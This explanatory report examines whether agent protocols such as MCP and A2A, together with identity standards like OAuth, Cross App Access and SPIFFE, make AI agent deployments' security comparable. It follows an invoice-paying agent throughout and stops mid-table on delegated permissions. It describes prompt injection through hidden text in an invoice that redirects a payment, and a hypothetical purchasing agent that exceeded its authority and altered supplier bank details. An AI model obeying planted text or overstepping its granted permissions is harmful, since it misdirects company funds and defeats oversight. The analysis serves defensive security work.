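# Shared standards for connecting AI agents to company systems, and whether they would make deployment security comparable

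## Why would AI agents and company systems need a common way to connect?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through other software. For example, an agent can pay a bill, while a chatbot can only explain how to pay it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding" software that equips the model with tools.

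To be useful in a company, an agent has to reach company systems, meaning the software an organisation runs or rents that the agent may read from or act on, such as databases, payment systems and mail services. Different vendors built these systems at different times, and each accepts requests in its own format. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) states that "every new data source requires its own custom implementation." To solve this problem, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, offered a protocol, which is an agreed set of messages and rules by which two programs communicate. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets agents find and call tools, while Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google began in 2025, lets agents describe themselves and hand tasks to one another.

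Yang, Chai and colleagues (2025) wrote in *A Survey of AI Agent Protocols* that agent protocols make integration easier, reduce development work and provide "inherent mechanisms for maintaining security and governance". The security and governance benefit is much harder to establish than the other two. One version of the claim is that shared standards would let organisations compare how secure their agents are, which is an attractive idea but far from obviously true.

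### An agent that handles invoices

For example, a company might order 40 office chairs for €6,000 and receive the supplier's invoice by email. An agent in the accounts department opens the message, looks up the order, checks that the quantity and price match, and prepares a payment for a member of staff to release. To do this, the agent uses the company's mail service, order database and payment system. Each system offers the agent operations such as "read message", "find order" or "create draft payment", and each of these operations is called a tool.

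Before acting on a request, the payment system should make two checks. Authentication checks who or what is making the request, such as whether it is the accounts agent or another program that has copied the agent's password. Authorisation determines what the requester may do. For example, if the accounts agent may draft payments but not release them, it will pass authentication but fail authorisation when it tries to send money by itself.

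Now suppose another company buys the same agent, connects it to a different bank and lets it release any payment under €5,000 without human review. This is a different deployment of the same product. A deployment is one agent as an organisation runs it, including its model, tools, permissions, safeguards and connected systems, and these mostly determine whether a mistake costs money.

A fraudster could add a line to an invoice in white type on a white background, saying that the supplier has changed banks and giving a new account number. A clerk would not see the line, but the agent reads it and may act on it. This is called prompt injection, where text planted in material an agent reads leads it to act against its user's wishes. Authentication does not catch it, because the request to the payment system really does come from the accounts agent. Authorisation may not catch it either, because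 drafting payments is the agent's job. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that the large AI developers support, called prompt injection "a currently unsolved weakness in large language models" in its *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026).

### 360 connectors or 42 adapters

The usual case for a common interface starts with the number of connectors a company would otherwise need. A connector is code that turns one agent's requests into the form that one system accepts. If a company has 12 agents and each must reach all 30 of its systems, it needs 12 × 30 = 360 connectors. With a shared protocol, each agent and each system needs only one adapter, which makes 12 + 30 = 42. Adding a thirteenth agent would take 30 more connectors without the protocol, or one more adapter with it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a smaller example, in which five agent frameworks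 and 20 tools need 100 integrations, or 25 with MCP.

The figure of 360 connectors is a maximum, because not every agent needs every system. The invoice agent, for example, doesn't need the personnel files. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) says that connecting M applications to N tools took "up to" M × N integrations. If each of the 12 agents used three systems, the company would need 36 connectors, fewer than the 42 adapters needed with a shared protocol. The break-even point is 3.5 systems per agent. Below it, a single company that had to write everything itself would do more work with the shared protocol than without it.

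The argument still holds because a company seldom has to write every adapter itself. The vendor of a payment system can write one adapter and supply it to all its customers, so the saving is mostly to the market as a whole. Real companies also have far more than 30 systems. In Salesforce's *Multi-Agent Adoption to Surge 67% by 2027* (2026), a survey by a firm that sells integration software, large organisations reported an average of 12 agents and 957 applications. That gives 11,484 possible pairs, compared with 969 adapters under a shared standard. No company would build every connection in either case, but the first number is large enough to discourage people from connecting each pair separately.

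Adapters carry requests and replies, but they do not define what the contents mean. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026) states that MCP standardises "interoperability rather than meaning". *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (2025) draws the older distinction underlying this point, between syntactic interoperability (agreement on formats) and semantic interoperability (interpreting the data consistently). In the chair order, the database might hold the price before tax, €6,000, while the invoice shows €7,200 with 20% tax included. Both figures are correctly formatted, but someone still has to make sure that the agent treats them as different quantities.

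The number of permission decisions also stays at 360 rather than falling to 42, because someone in the company must decide, for each agent and each system, whether the agent may connect and, if so, which tools it may use and within what limits. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), asks the public, as an open question, how a company can grant an agent only the permissions it needs when nobody can fully predict what the agent will do.

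*Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) describes how a limit can disappear even after someone has set it. In its example, an instruction to send one summary to one person becomes a credential that permits sending mail, and then a check that the credential is valid. None of these steps enforces the original restriction, although each verifies something. In the accounts department, "pay €6,000 for the chairs to the account on file" would become "may create payments", and the payment system would check only that the agent's credential had not expired.

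Adapters also need upkeep. IBM's *What are AI agent protocols?* warns that many of the protocols are young and that early adopters must adjust to breaking changes. A breaking change in a custom connector affects one pair of programs, but one in the protocol may require work on all 42 adapters. Wei and Xiong point out that the tools behind the adapters can also change their behaviour while keeping the same name and inputs. The number of adapters is therefore a reasonable measure of the initial work but a poor measure of the maintenance that follows. *Designing Intelligent Enterprise Agents* (2026) seems about right in calling MCP and A2A "useful carriers" that do not by themselves solve authorisation, policy or accountability.

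### The security case is four claims

Governments are interested in common interfaces for reasons beyond saving programmers' time. When NIST launched a programme on agent standards in February 2026, it warned in *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* of a "fragmented ecosystem and stunted adoption" if agents could not work with other systems and people could not rely on them. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed what companies and researchers had told NIST and reported wide agreement that security worries hold back adoption. That agreement does not show that a shared protocol would resolve the worries. The argument that it would help depends on at least four claims, each needing separate evidence.

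One reason is that a shared protocol leaves a single design to review. Custom connectors tend to be built in haste. A working group at the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used sign-in standards, reported in its *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026) that identity teams get days rather than months to give agents access, and fall back on API keys, the fixed passwords that programs use. Specialists can examine one common sign-in procedure far more closely than a company's own staff can examine 360 improvised ones. But that review covers only the design, and the adapters are still separate pieces of code by separate authors. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* notes that companies typically install MCP servers, the adapters on the system side, straight from public code repositories with no mandatory review. Any flaw in the shared design also affects everyone who uses it.

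Another claim is that a common interface could give companies one place to cut off an agent's access. The invoice agent may hold a mail password, a database login and a payment key, and if it starts to misbehave, someone has to find and cancel all three. Members of the OpenID Foundation had seen credentials in production that lasted four months, although the foundation recommends minutes for most agent operations. If all three systems accepted short-lived credentials from one central service, an administrator could stop the agent there. A common interface makes this easier to build, but the company must still run the central service and every system must enforce its decisions. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agent identity, adds that central management is hard under any protocol when agents run on employees' own machines under the employees' accounts. *AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang,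 2026) also found that MCP did not require systems to cancel credentials when a session closed.

Logs are in a similar position. The OpenID Foundation describes insurance companies whose agents decide claims while signed in as human adjusters, so the records attribute the agents' decisions to people. A useful log entry for the chair payment would identify the agent, the employee it acted for, the service that issued its permission, the limits and time window of that permission, and whether the payment system accepted the request. If all 30 systems recorded those items in the same way, an investigator could follow one payment from the email to the bank. But Zheng and Zhang, who examined MCP, A2A and two other agent protocols, found that none required a full audit trail and that MCP left logging optional. Uniform logs would therefore require another agreement in addition to the one on how to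 connect.

The remaining claim, which needs testing, is that shared standards would make security results comparable. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists among its activities security evaluations meant to inform "protocol development and consumer comparison". The reasoning is roughly that if every deployment presents its tools in the same way, a tester can send the same attacks to each and compare the results, which would amount to a security benchmark. A finance director could then ask whether the company's invoice agent resists planted text better or worse than those of other firms.

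Precedent supports the first three claims more than the fourth. Andrew Shikiar, who heads the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for sign-in standards, argued in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that online shopping grew only once the browser padlock gave people a reason to trust a stranger's website with a card number. The padlock shows that the connection is encrypted and that the site holds a certificate for its address, but it never showed whether one shop protected card numbers better than another. Shikiar's requirements for agents are verifiable identity, limits that a person sets, and actions that trace back to a person who can withdraw the authority. They do not include a way to rank deployments.

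### Three documents that share one name

People use the word "standard" for different kinds of document, which is part of the difficulty. An interface specification defines the messages, such as how an agent requests the chair order from the database and what form the answer takes. MCP is one example. A list of required security controls sets out the protections an organisation must have, such as separate credentials for each agent or a second person's approval for payments above €5,000. NIST's SP 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls for information systems in general, supplies material for such lists. A test method specifies which attacks to run, how many times, on what set-up, and what counts as a success for the attacker. NIST's evaluations of agent hijacking, in which testers try to take over an agent, fall into this category.

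Published guidance does not always include technical specifications. *AI Identity* (2026), which sorts documents on agent identity by type, classes the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* from the security organisation OWASP as a guideline. The list names ten risks and ways to reduce them, but it defines no identity protocol and no controls that a programmer could implement directly.

Suppose the accounts department has only the interface specification and follows it exactly. Its agent has conformance, which means that a test has shown it does what a written standard requires. Its request to create a payment is well formed and the payment system can read it, but the same would be true if the amount were €60,000 or the account belonged to a thief. Zheng and Zhang's checking software separates breaches of a specification from protections that the specification never required, and they found both.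 MCP required servers to clean the output of tools before returning it, and the official toolkit did not do so, which is a breach. A2A set no limit on the permissions that one agent could pass to another, so a program could conform fully and still pass on too many. The OpenID Foundation would like conformance marks that other programs can check automatically, but such a mark would show only that a program met the requirements behind it.

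Adding a list of controls introduces a rule that payments need a second approver. The rule does not specify what an approval message should look like, so two payment vendors may build incompatible versions. Having the rule also does not show that it works, because a clerk who sees the right supplier and the right amount may well approve a payment to the wrong account.

To find out, the company could plant false bank details in 200 test invoices and count how many payments go to the false accounts. If six do, the attack success rate, the share of test attacks that achieve the attacker's goal, is 3%. This result is evidence about this deployment, but it doesn't show which protection to add or give a tester a way to connect to other companies' systems. A second company that writes its own 200 invoices and gets 1% may have a safer agent or just easier invoices. In a January 2026 notice, NIST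 asked the public for help with this difficulty, namely how to assess the security of a particular agent when not every threat applies to every agent.

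## What do the agent protocols standardise?

The accounts agent from the chair order might use MCP to reach the payment system and A2A to ask another firm's agent to check the supplier. Both specifications use the same terms to show how binding each provision is. "Must" means it is required, "should" means it is recommended but a developer may skip it for a good reason, and "may" means it is optional.

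### One MCP call, from connection to draft payment

An MCP server on the payment system's side acts as an adapter that offers the system's tools. The agent's software includes a client, which sends requests to the server and passes the replies to the language model. An administrator usually gives the client the server's address.

The two programs then need to use the same version of the protocol. MCP names its revisions by date. The newest is 2026-07-28, the fifth release according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Model Context Protocol's *Versioning and Compatibility* (2026) requires every request to state which revision it uses. A server that doesn't support that revision must return an error listing the ones it does support, and the client can try again with one of those. A client can also choose to send a discovery request first, to learn the server's versions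 and capabilities, and every server must be able to answer it.

Next, the client requests the list of tools. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) gives each tool a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema that lists the tool's inputs and their types. The payment system might list a tool named "create_draft_payment" with the description "Prepares a payment to a supplier for a member of staff to release". Its schema would require a supplier number, an amount and a currency. The server may leave out tools that the caller has no permission to use, so the accounts agent's list might not include "release_payment".

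The client shows these descriptions to the model, which uses them to pick a tool. Code that a programmer writes from a system's documentation does the same thing every time, but the model reads the descriptions afresh during each task, so one vague or altered sentence can change what the agent does. MCP specifies where the description goes in the message, but it can't ensure that the description is accurate. Servers can attach optional notes about how a tool behaves, which clients must treat as untrusted unless they trust the server.

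Once the model has chosen, the client sends the call. In simplified form, it looks like this:

```json
{
  "version": "2026-07-28",
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "create_draft_payment",
    "arguments": {
      "supplier": "S-2041",
      "amount": 6000,
      "currency": "EUR"
    }
  }
}
```

A real message has longer field names, a request number and a list of what the client can do. The server must check the inputs, and can use the schema to confirm that the amount is a number and that the currency is present.

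If the call succeeds, the server returns a result marked as complete, with content such as "Draft payment 8841 created". If the supplier number doesn't exist, the result contains an error message in ordinary language, which the client should pass to the model so that it can correct the call. The server can also return a result marked "input_required" if it needs more input, such as a confirmation from the user. The client then gets that input and resends the original call with the input attached.

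### The July 2026 revision and the risk of paying twice

In earlier versions of the protocol, the client and server opened a session with a handshake, and the server could keep information about the client until the session ended. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the removal of both the handshake and the session. Each request is now independent, so any copy of a server can answer it, which makes large services easier to run. A server that needs to keep information between requests returns a reference, such as draft number 8841, and the model includes it in the next call. The reference only identifies the draft, so the server should still check on every call that the caller is allowed to access it.

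Requests sent over the web must also carry the tool's name in a header, outside the body of the message. According to the release announcement by Model Context Protocol (2026), this lets a gateway (a program that routes a company's traffic) authorise requests without opening the message. The company could then block the tool "release_payment" for all its agents in one place.

Zheng and Zhang found that MCP did not require systems to cancel credentials when a session closed. MCP no longer has sessions, so the finding no longer applies as written, but the concern remains because a credential now lasts as long as its issuer allows. Akamai, which sells security services, made a similar point before the revision was released. It said the revision removed the risk of session hijacking, but warned that it leaves developers to build critical security boundaries themselves.

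The revision also makes it more important to handle repeated requests safely, because a client that loses its connection while waiting for a reply must send the call again as a new request with a new number. If the payment system had already created the €6,000 draft and only the reply was lost, the second call would look like a new instruction, and the system could create a second draft. An operation is idempotent if it has the same effect whether it runs once or twice. TinyFish's *the protocol learned to stop and ask* quotes guidance from the US National Security Agency that idempotency "is not directly enforced by MCP". The payment system therefore needs its own rule, such as refusing a second draft for the same invoice number. Two companies could both conform to the protocol even if only one had such a rule.

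A client that supports only the July revision fails with a server that supports only earlier ones, and the reverse combination fails too, so one side has to support both. The official toolkit for the TypeScript programming language supports both, but its client still uses the old greeting unless a developer changes a setting, according to Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*. A feature that MCP has marked for removal also normally stays in the specification for at least twelve months. Two companies that both "use MCP" may therefore follow different rules for some time.

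Those rules can become stricter from one revision to the next. Servers may now ask the user questions only while they are handling a request from that user's client, so that users don't receive unexpected prompts. This was previously a recommendation, according to a post on the draft by Model Context Protocol (2026). Saying that a deployment conforms to MCP therefore means little without the revision date.

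### Handing a task to another agent

Suppose the chair supplier is new, and the accounts department wants to confirm that the bank account on the invoice belongs to the supplier. An outside firm runs an agent that does such checks. MCP could present the firm's service as another tool, but A2A is better suited to it because the check may take two days and need further information along the way.

The outside firm publishes an agent card, a file that describes its agent. Under version 1.0 of the A2A specification, the card gives the agent's identity and skills, the address for requests and the authentication required. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, explains that the card sits at a fixed path on the firm's website, so a client that knows the site's address can find it. The card also lists the ways of connecting in the firm's order of preference, each with a version number,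 and the client uses the first one it supports. The client has to state which version of A2A it is using on every request. If it doesn't, the server assumes version 0.3, which is incompatible with 1.0.

The accounts agent then sends a message asking for the check. The other agent can answer a simple question directly, but for longer work it opens a task, which has its own identifier and a state. Version 1.0 defines nine states:

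- "submitted" and "working", while the task is active
- "input required" and "authorisation required", while it is paused
- "completed", "failed", "cancelled" and "rejected", which are final
- "unspecified", which is only a technical placeholder

The bank check might go from submitted to working, then pause because the agent needs the supplier's company registration number. It would then return to working and end as completed, after which the task accepts no more messages.

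The other agent returns the result as an artifact, which can be a document, an image or structured data. Here it might be a one-page report confirming that the name on the account matches the supplier. By default the client waits for the task to finish or pause, which would suit a two-day check poorly. It can instead request an immediate reply and then check the task's state periodically, keep a connection open for updates, or give the other agent an address to notify.

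A2A is designed to treat agents as opaque, so they don't have to reveal their memory, tools or plans to each other. Competing firms could hardly cooperate otherwise. But the accounts department sees only a completed task and a report, not how the other agent reached its answer. The answer has the same form whether the agent consulted a bank's records or compared the invoice with the supplier's website, which a fraudster could have built.

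Version 1.0 of A2A sets out how a firm can sign its card. According to Ghumare (2026), in the second part of *A2A v1.0*, a valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key issued the card and that nobody has altered it since. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) describes signing less carefully, as "cryptographic identity verification". The client still has to decide whether to deal with the organisation behind the key, because a fraudster can set up a website, publish a card and sign it correctly.

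### Agent Network Protocol and Agora

The Agent Network Protocol is for agents whose owners have no earlier relationship and no shared sign-in service. The chair manufacturer's agent, for example, might belong to a small firm abroad that the accounts department has never dealt with. The protocol gives each agent an identifier on its owner's web domain, where other agents can find the key needed to check its signature. Each agent also publishes a description of the actions it offers. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 18 agent protocols, reports that this description can include rules on when a person must authorise an action.

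Agora, which Samuele Marro and colleagues proposed in 2024, lets agents agree on message formats themselves. A company with 500 suppliers can't negotiate a separate format with each one by hand, and having language models interpret every message would be slow and expensive. With Agora, two agents can begin in ordinary language. If they often exchange the same kind of message, they write down a format for it so that ordinary code can handle those messages. Each agent identifies the format of a message by a short fingerprint computed from the document that describes it. When a message doesn't fit, the agents can negotiate again.

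| Protocol | What it connects | How the parties find each other | Who maintains the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | An agent and the tools of a company system | Usually an address that an administrator enters; a discovery request can supply the details | A project of the Agentic AI Foundation, begun by Anthropic |
| A2A | Two agents, often from different vendors | A card at a fixed web path, a catalogue or manual set-up | A project of the Agentic AI Foundation, begun by Google |
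| Agent Network Protocol | Agents whose owners have no earlier relationship | Descriptions that agents publish on the web | An open-source community |
| Agora | Agents without a message format in common | A fingerprint identifies the shared format; finding the other agent is a separate matter | The researchers who proposed it and other contributors |

MCP and A2A have had the same host since 17 August 2026, when A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, a part of the Linux Foundation that looks after open software for agents. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reported that the foundation had grown from fewer than 40 members in December 2025 to more than 250, with Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI among its main backers. A shared host may make coordination easier, but MCP and A2A remain separate specifications with their own versions and different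 security requirements.

### Two companies can conform and share few safeguards

Yuan and colleagues rated security support as explicit in A2A, the Agent Network Protocol and Agora, and as partial in MCP. These ratings are too coarse to show which safeguards a particular company would have in place. For MCP and A2A, which have the broadest industry backing of the four, the status of individual safeguards is more informative.

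| Safeguard | MCP, July 2026 revision | A2A, version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Checking inputs before acting on them | Required | Required |
| Refusing callers who lack permission | Required, as "proper access controls" | Required |
| Refusing missing or invalid credentials | Required only if the server uses the optional authorisation procedure | Required |
| Letting a person refuse an action | Recommended | Possible, by pausing the task |
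| Signing the published description | Absent | Optional |
| Keeping a log for audits | Recommended | Not required |
| Recognising a repeated request | Absent | Optional |
| Fixing what a tool or skill name means | Absent | Absent |

MCP servers must have proper access controls, but Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes the standard procedure for granting access optional. A server that adopts the procedure must meet many strict requirements, including checking that each credential was issued for that particular server. If the server runs on the same machine as the agent, the specification advises against using the procedure, and the server gets its credentials from its environment, for example from a stored password. One company could therefore rely on short-lived credentials while another relies on a password and a firewall, and both could reasonably call their access controls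 proper because the specification doesn't define the word.

MCP also makes recommendations to clients, including five safeguards that a company could adopt independently: asking the user to confirm sensitive operations, showing the user the inputs before sending them, checking results before the model reads them, setting time limits on calls, and logging the use of tools. All 32 possible combinations of these safeguards are compatible with MCP's requirements. One company might adopt only the first two and another only the last two, so that they have none of the five in common. An employee at the first company might notice a planted bank account number when shown the payment details in advance, while the second company would have a record of the payment afterwards.

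"Should" is meant to be stronger than "may", and a developer who skips a recommendation is supposed to have weighed the consequences. But an outsider can't tell from the messages alone whether the developer did. Some recommendations also concern things that never appear in the messages between client and server, such as whether a person saw a confirmation window, so a conformance test that examines only messages would miss them.

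A2A gives implementers less choice about credentials, but still some. *A2A Protocol*, a summary of version 1.0, quotes a rule that servers must authenticate every request according to the requirements on their own card. The card can require a fixed API key or a stronger form of sign-in, so servers that follow the same rule can have quite different levels of protection. The JavaScript server in Ghumare's guide starts with authentication switched off, which is normal for a code sample but risky to copy.

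A protocol requirement does not guarantee that a safeguard is present. WorkOS (2026), a company that sells sign-in software, described two of MCP's mandatory credential checks as "still widely omitted", including the server's check that a credential was meant for it. Anyone comparing two deployments would need to know which protocol revision each one follows, which options it uses and whether the mandatory parts work.

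### When the message is valid but the meaning is unclear

None of these safeguards deals with ambiguous requests. Yuan and colleagues compare agent protocols with human conversation, which needs a channel, a common language and a way to check that both people mean the same thing. In their example, a human travel agent told to book a flight to Springfield would ask whether the customer meant the one in Illinois or Massachusetts. An agent protocol can deliver the same instruction correctly and in a valid format without prompting anyone to ask which city was meant.

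The survey graded each protocol's support for nine features as explicit, partial, or little to none. Of the 18 protocols, 13 had explicit support for carrying messages and 12 for defining message formats. Only A2A, Agora and the less widely known PXP had explicit support for clarification, meaning a way to resolve an ambiguous request. MCP received the lowest grade on all three features that concern meaning. Yuan and colleagues based the grades mainly on official specifications and stated design goals, without testing the protocols in use, and they caution against treating the results as a ranking.

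The grade for MCP's clarification support looks too low. MCP servers have been able to ask users for more information since the June 2025 revision (Model Context Protocol 2025, list of changes), and the July 2026 revision keeps this ability through the "input_required" result. A2A received the top grade, and its "input required" state does much the same job. The two differ because A2A was designed for longer exchanges between agents, but the differences hardly justify grades at opposite ends of the scale.

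Even so, the survey's broader conclusion holds up. Suppose a manager tells the accounts agent to "pay Meyer for the chairs", and the company has two suppliers with that name. If the agent sent the name to the payment system, the server could find both suppliers and request a choice. But the tool's schema requires a supplier number, so the model will probably look up the name, pick one of the two and send "S-2041". The server then receives a precise instruction to pay what may be the wrong company, with nothing in the request to show that the original instruction was ambiguous.

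The chairs' prices with and without tax can cause the same trouble. If the schema has an "amount" field whose description doesn't mention tax, either price is valid, and the supplier may receive €1,200 too little even though nobody has attacked the agent.

Delegation between agents is another source of confusion, because A2A describes skills only by names, tags, descriptions and examples. A skill called "verify supplier" could mean checking that a company exists or that a bank account belongs to it. The accounts agent's model has to infer which from the card. If it infers the wrong meaning, it may receive an accurate report on a different check from the one the accounts department needed.

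Earlier protocols were designed to fix the meaning of messages in advance. KQML and FIPA-ACL, developed from the 1990s onwards, labelled each message by its purpose and relied on manually written formal vocabularies. Yuan and colleagues describe these systems as expressive but often too rigid for open-ended settings and hard to combine with later web software. The newer protocols are much easier to adopt because they leave most questions of meaning to the model and the developers who build around it.

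Developers then fill the gap with instructions to the model, extra code around the tools and rules for particular tasks. One company might tell its agent to stop whenever two suppliers have similar names, while another might let the agent choose the supplier paid most recently. These decisions affect which supplier gets paid, but a conformance test would not check them because they are not part of the protocol.

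## How does a system check which agent is acting and what it may do?

A developer who has a day to connect the accounts agent to the payment system will be tempted to give the agent a permanent API key or let it sign in as an employee, such as Maria, a clerk in the accounts department. Both shortcuts work immediately, but they give the payment system very little information about who is making each request.

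### A permanent key or a borrowed account

With a permanent key, the payment system can check only that the key is valid. The request may come from the accounts agent, a test copy left running, or a thief who found the key in a configuration file. The key doesn't show which employee wanted the payment or whether the job the key was issued for has ended.

Using Maria's account is worse in one respect, because the payment system records the wrong actor instead of none. Suppose the company requires two people to handle every payment above €5,000. One agent, signed in as Maria, drafts the €6,000 payment, and a second agent, signed in as her colleague Tom, approves it. The payment system records two people, although neither has looked at the invoice.

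*An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical purchasing agent that a team hurriedly connects through an existing account with broad permissions. Two weeks later, auditors find orders that exceed the agent's authority and supplier bank details that it changed during a "data fix", which the finance system approved automatically. The investigators have chat records, fragments of prompts and tool logs, but can't clearly establish what happened from them.

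These shortcuts are common in at least one part of the market. *Securing agentic AI* (Leung, 2025) reports an analysis by the software company Okta of plugins that connect security applications to Microsoft Copilot. Of the sign-in methods, 75% were permanent API keys, 20% were usernames and passwords, and 5% used OAuth, the standard for limited access that Okta recommends. These figures are only a rough indication, because Okta sells identity software and published plugin files don't show how companies configured their live systems.

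In its August 2026 blog post, NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates it. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, adds that an agent should never share its identity with another agent or a human administrator. The payment system could then record that the accounts agent acted for Maria.

### What an OAuth token tells the payment system

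MCP's optional authorisation procedure builds on OAuth 2.0, which lets one program obtain limited access to another without receiving the user's password. An authorisation server gives the agent an access token, a piece of data that the agent attaches to each request. The company's own identity service can be this server, but for rented software the vendor often runs it.

Some tokens are random strings that only the issuer can interpret. Others contain readable fields, which look roughly like this once plain names replace the technical ones:

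```json
{
  "token_id": "T1",
  "issuer": "company-identity-service",
  "user": "maria",
  "agent": "accounts-agent",
  "valid_for": "payment-system",
  "permits": ["create_draft_payment"],
  "issued_at": "09:00",
  "expires_at": "09:10"
}
```

The issuer signs these fields with a private key, and the payment system checks the signature with the matching public key. If someone changes "create_draft_payment" to "release_payment", the signature no longer matches and the payment system rejects the token.

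The "valid_for" field lets the payment system reject tokens meant for other services, such as the mail service. Without this check, anyone who broke into the mail service could collect the agent's tokens there and use them to create payments. WorkOS found that many MCP servers still omit this check.

"Create draft payment" is a broad permission, since it covers any supplier and any amount. NIST points to an OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests, which can express finer limits. With it, the token could permit one draft of up to €6,000 to supplier S-2041. But the payment system has to interpret and enforce these limits, and the company has to decide what to set for each kind of task.

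A stolen token is useful only until it expires. A thief who copies T1 can use it for at most ten minutes, compared with four months for some credentials that OpenID Foundation members found. When a token expires, the agent has to request another, and the issuer can refuse.

If an administrator revokes T1 at 09:04 to stop the agent early, the effect depends on how the payment system checks tokens. It will reject the agent's next request if it checks every request with the issuer, but if it checks only the signature and expiry time, it will accept T1 for another six minutes, because revoking the token doesn't change either. Checking with the issuer every time is safer but slower, and payments stop if the issuer is unavailable. So two deployments that use identical tokens can differ in how quickly they can stop an agent.

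T1 is also a bearer token, so it works for whoever holds it. An extension called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession ties a token to a private key that the agent keeps. The agent uses the key to sign a proof for each request, which a thief who has copied only the token can't do. The extension won't help if the thief controls the agent's computer and can use the key there. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

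### Cross App Access, step by step

With ordinary OAuth, the employee often has to give consent. Maria would click "allow" on a page requesting permission for the accounts agent to use the payment system. The company's identity service may have handled her login to both applications but have no record that she connected them. With 12 agents and 30 systems, each employee could create up to 360 such connections, and an administrator would have to look for them in 30 places.

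Cross App Access (XAA), an open protocol that Okta promotes, moves this decision from the employee to the company. It builds on a proposed OAuth extension with the unwieldy name Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, which NIST lists among the emerging standards for agents. If the company rents its payment system from a vendor that runs its own authorisation server, the process is as follows:

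1. Maria signs in to the accounts agent through the company identity service. The agent receives a signed statement that she has logged in.
2. The agent sends this statement back to the identity service and asks for permission to create draft payments in the payment system on her behalf.
3. The identity service checks the company's rules. An administrator may have decided that accounts staff can use this agent with the payment system, but only for drafts. If the request fits the rules, the service issues a short-lived signed grant that names Maria, the agent and the payment vendor's authorisation server.
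4. The agent presents the grant to the vendor's server. The server checks the signature, confirms that the grant is meant for it and that the right agent is presenting it, and issues an access token. It can allow less than the agent requested.
5. The agent calls the payment system with the access token.

Maria doesn't see a consent page for the payment system, and the agent never receives her password. The grant from step 3 only lets the agent ask the vendor for a token, so it can't create a payment by itself.

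The administrator can now see the connection between the two applications and switch it off in one place, but this may not stop the agent immediately. Suppose grants last five minutes and access tokens last an hour. The agent gets a grant at 09:59, the administrator blocks the connection at 10:00, and the agent exchanges the grant for a token at 10:03. Unless the identity service also alerts the vendor, the agent can keep creating drafts until 11:03.

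XAA also requires both the agent and the payment system to trust the company's identity service, and the vendor's authorisation server to accept the new kind of grant. An old order database with its own list of passwords will need either new software or a separate arrangement. The company must still decide what each agent may do, but it can now do so centrally and apply one rule to a whole department.

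The individual payments also don't pass through the identity service, because the agent sends them directly to the vendor. For finer control, NIST mentions AuthZEN, a standard way for an application to consult a separate policy service. Before acting, the payment system could check with that service whether this agent may draft this particular payment.

### How SPIFFE identifies the running program

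In the XAA example, the identity service must verify that the program making the request in step 2 is the accounts agent. The agent could prove this with a stored password, but a thief could copy the password and impersonate the agent. The problem is more obvious at night, when the agent processes invoices with no employee signed in.

SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, identifies a workload, meaning a program running on a particular machine. Booth and colleagues describe SPIFFE and SPIRE, which is software that implements SPIFFE, as one way to identify and authenticate agents.

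An administrator first registers how to recognize the accounts agent, for example by the system account it runs under and the fingerprint of its software package. The entry also gives the agent a name within the company's domain, such as "accounts/invoice-agent". When the agent starts, it requests an identity document from a helper program on the same machine, without presenting a password. The helper gets the facts about the running program from the operating system and compares them with the entry. If they match, it gives the agent a signed document, which it renews automatically while the agent runs. In SPIRE, the certificate form of this document lasts an hour by default.

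The agent can then use this document instead of a stored password to prove its identity when it requests an OAuth token, which determines what the agent may do. A proposed standard called WIMSE is meant to extend workload identity to programs that work across several systems.

An AI agent's name is a weaker guide to its behaviour than an ordinary program's name is. Suppose the accounts agent uses a language model hosted by an outside company, and that company replaces the model overnight. The agent keeps its identity because the program on the accounts department's machine hasn't changed, but it may now respond differently to a suspicious invoice. The same can happen if someone edits instructions that the agent loads from a database. An agent that passed a security test last month could therefore behave differently today under the same name, so anyone comparing test results would have to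 record the model and instructions separately.

Companies also have to remove identities they no longer need. Booth and colleagues suggest SCIM, a standard for creating, updating and removing accounts across systems, as a possible way to manage agents. SCIM doesn't authenticate or authorise agents, but it could help an administrator remove a retired agent's accounts from all 30 systems.

### Permissions may only shrink

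Maria asks the accounts agent to prepare the payment for the chairs. The accounts agent asks a second agent that specialises in supplier records to look up the supplier's bank account. This is delegation, in which a person or agent passes a limited part of its permissions to another agent.

A permission can be treated as a set of allowed actions. Let M be everything Maria may do and C be everything the company allows the accounts agent to do for anyone. Let A be what the accounts agent may do in this task, and B what the second agent may do. The rule is:

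B ⊆ A ⊆ (M ∩ C)

In words, the second agent's permissions must be contained in the first agent's, and the first agent's must be contained in the actions that both Maria and the company's rules for the agent allow. Here is how that might look:

| Set | Permitted actions |
|---|---|
| M: Maria | Read invoices and orders; read and change supplier records; draft payments up to €10,000; release payments up to €5,000 |
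| C: the company's limit for the accounts agent | Read invoices, orders and supplier records; draft payments up to €8,000 |
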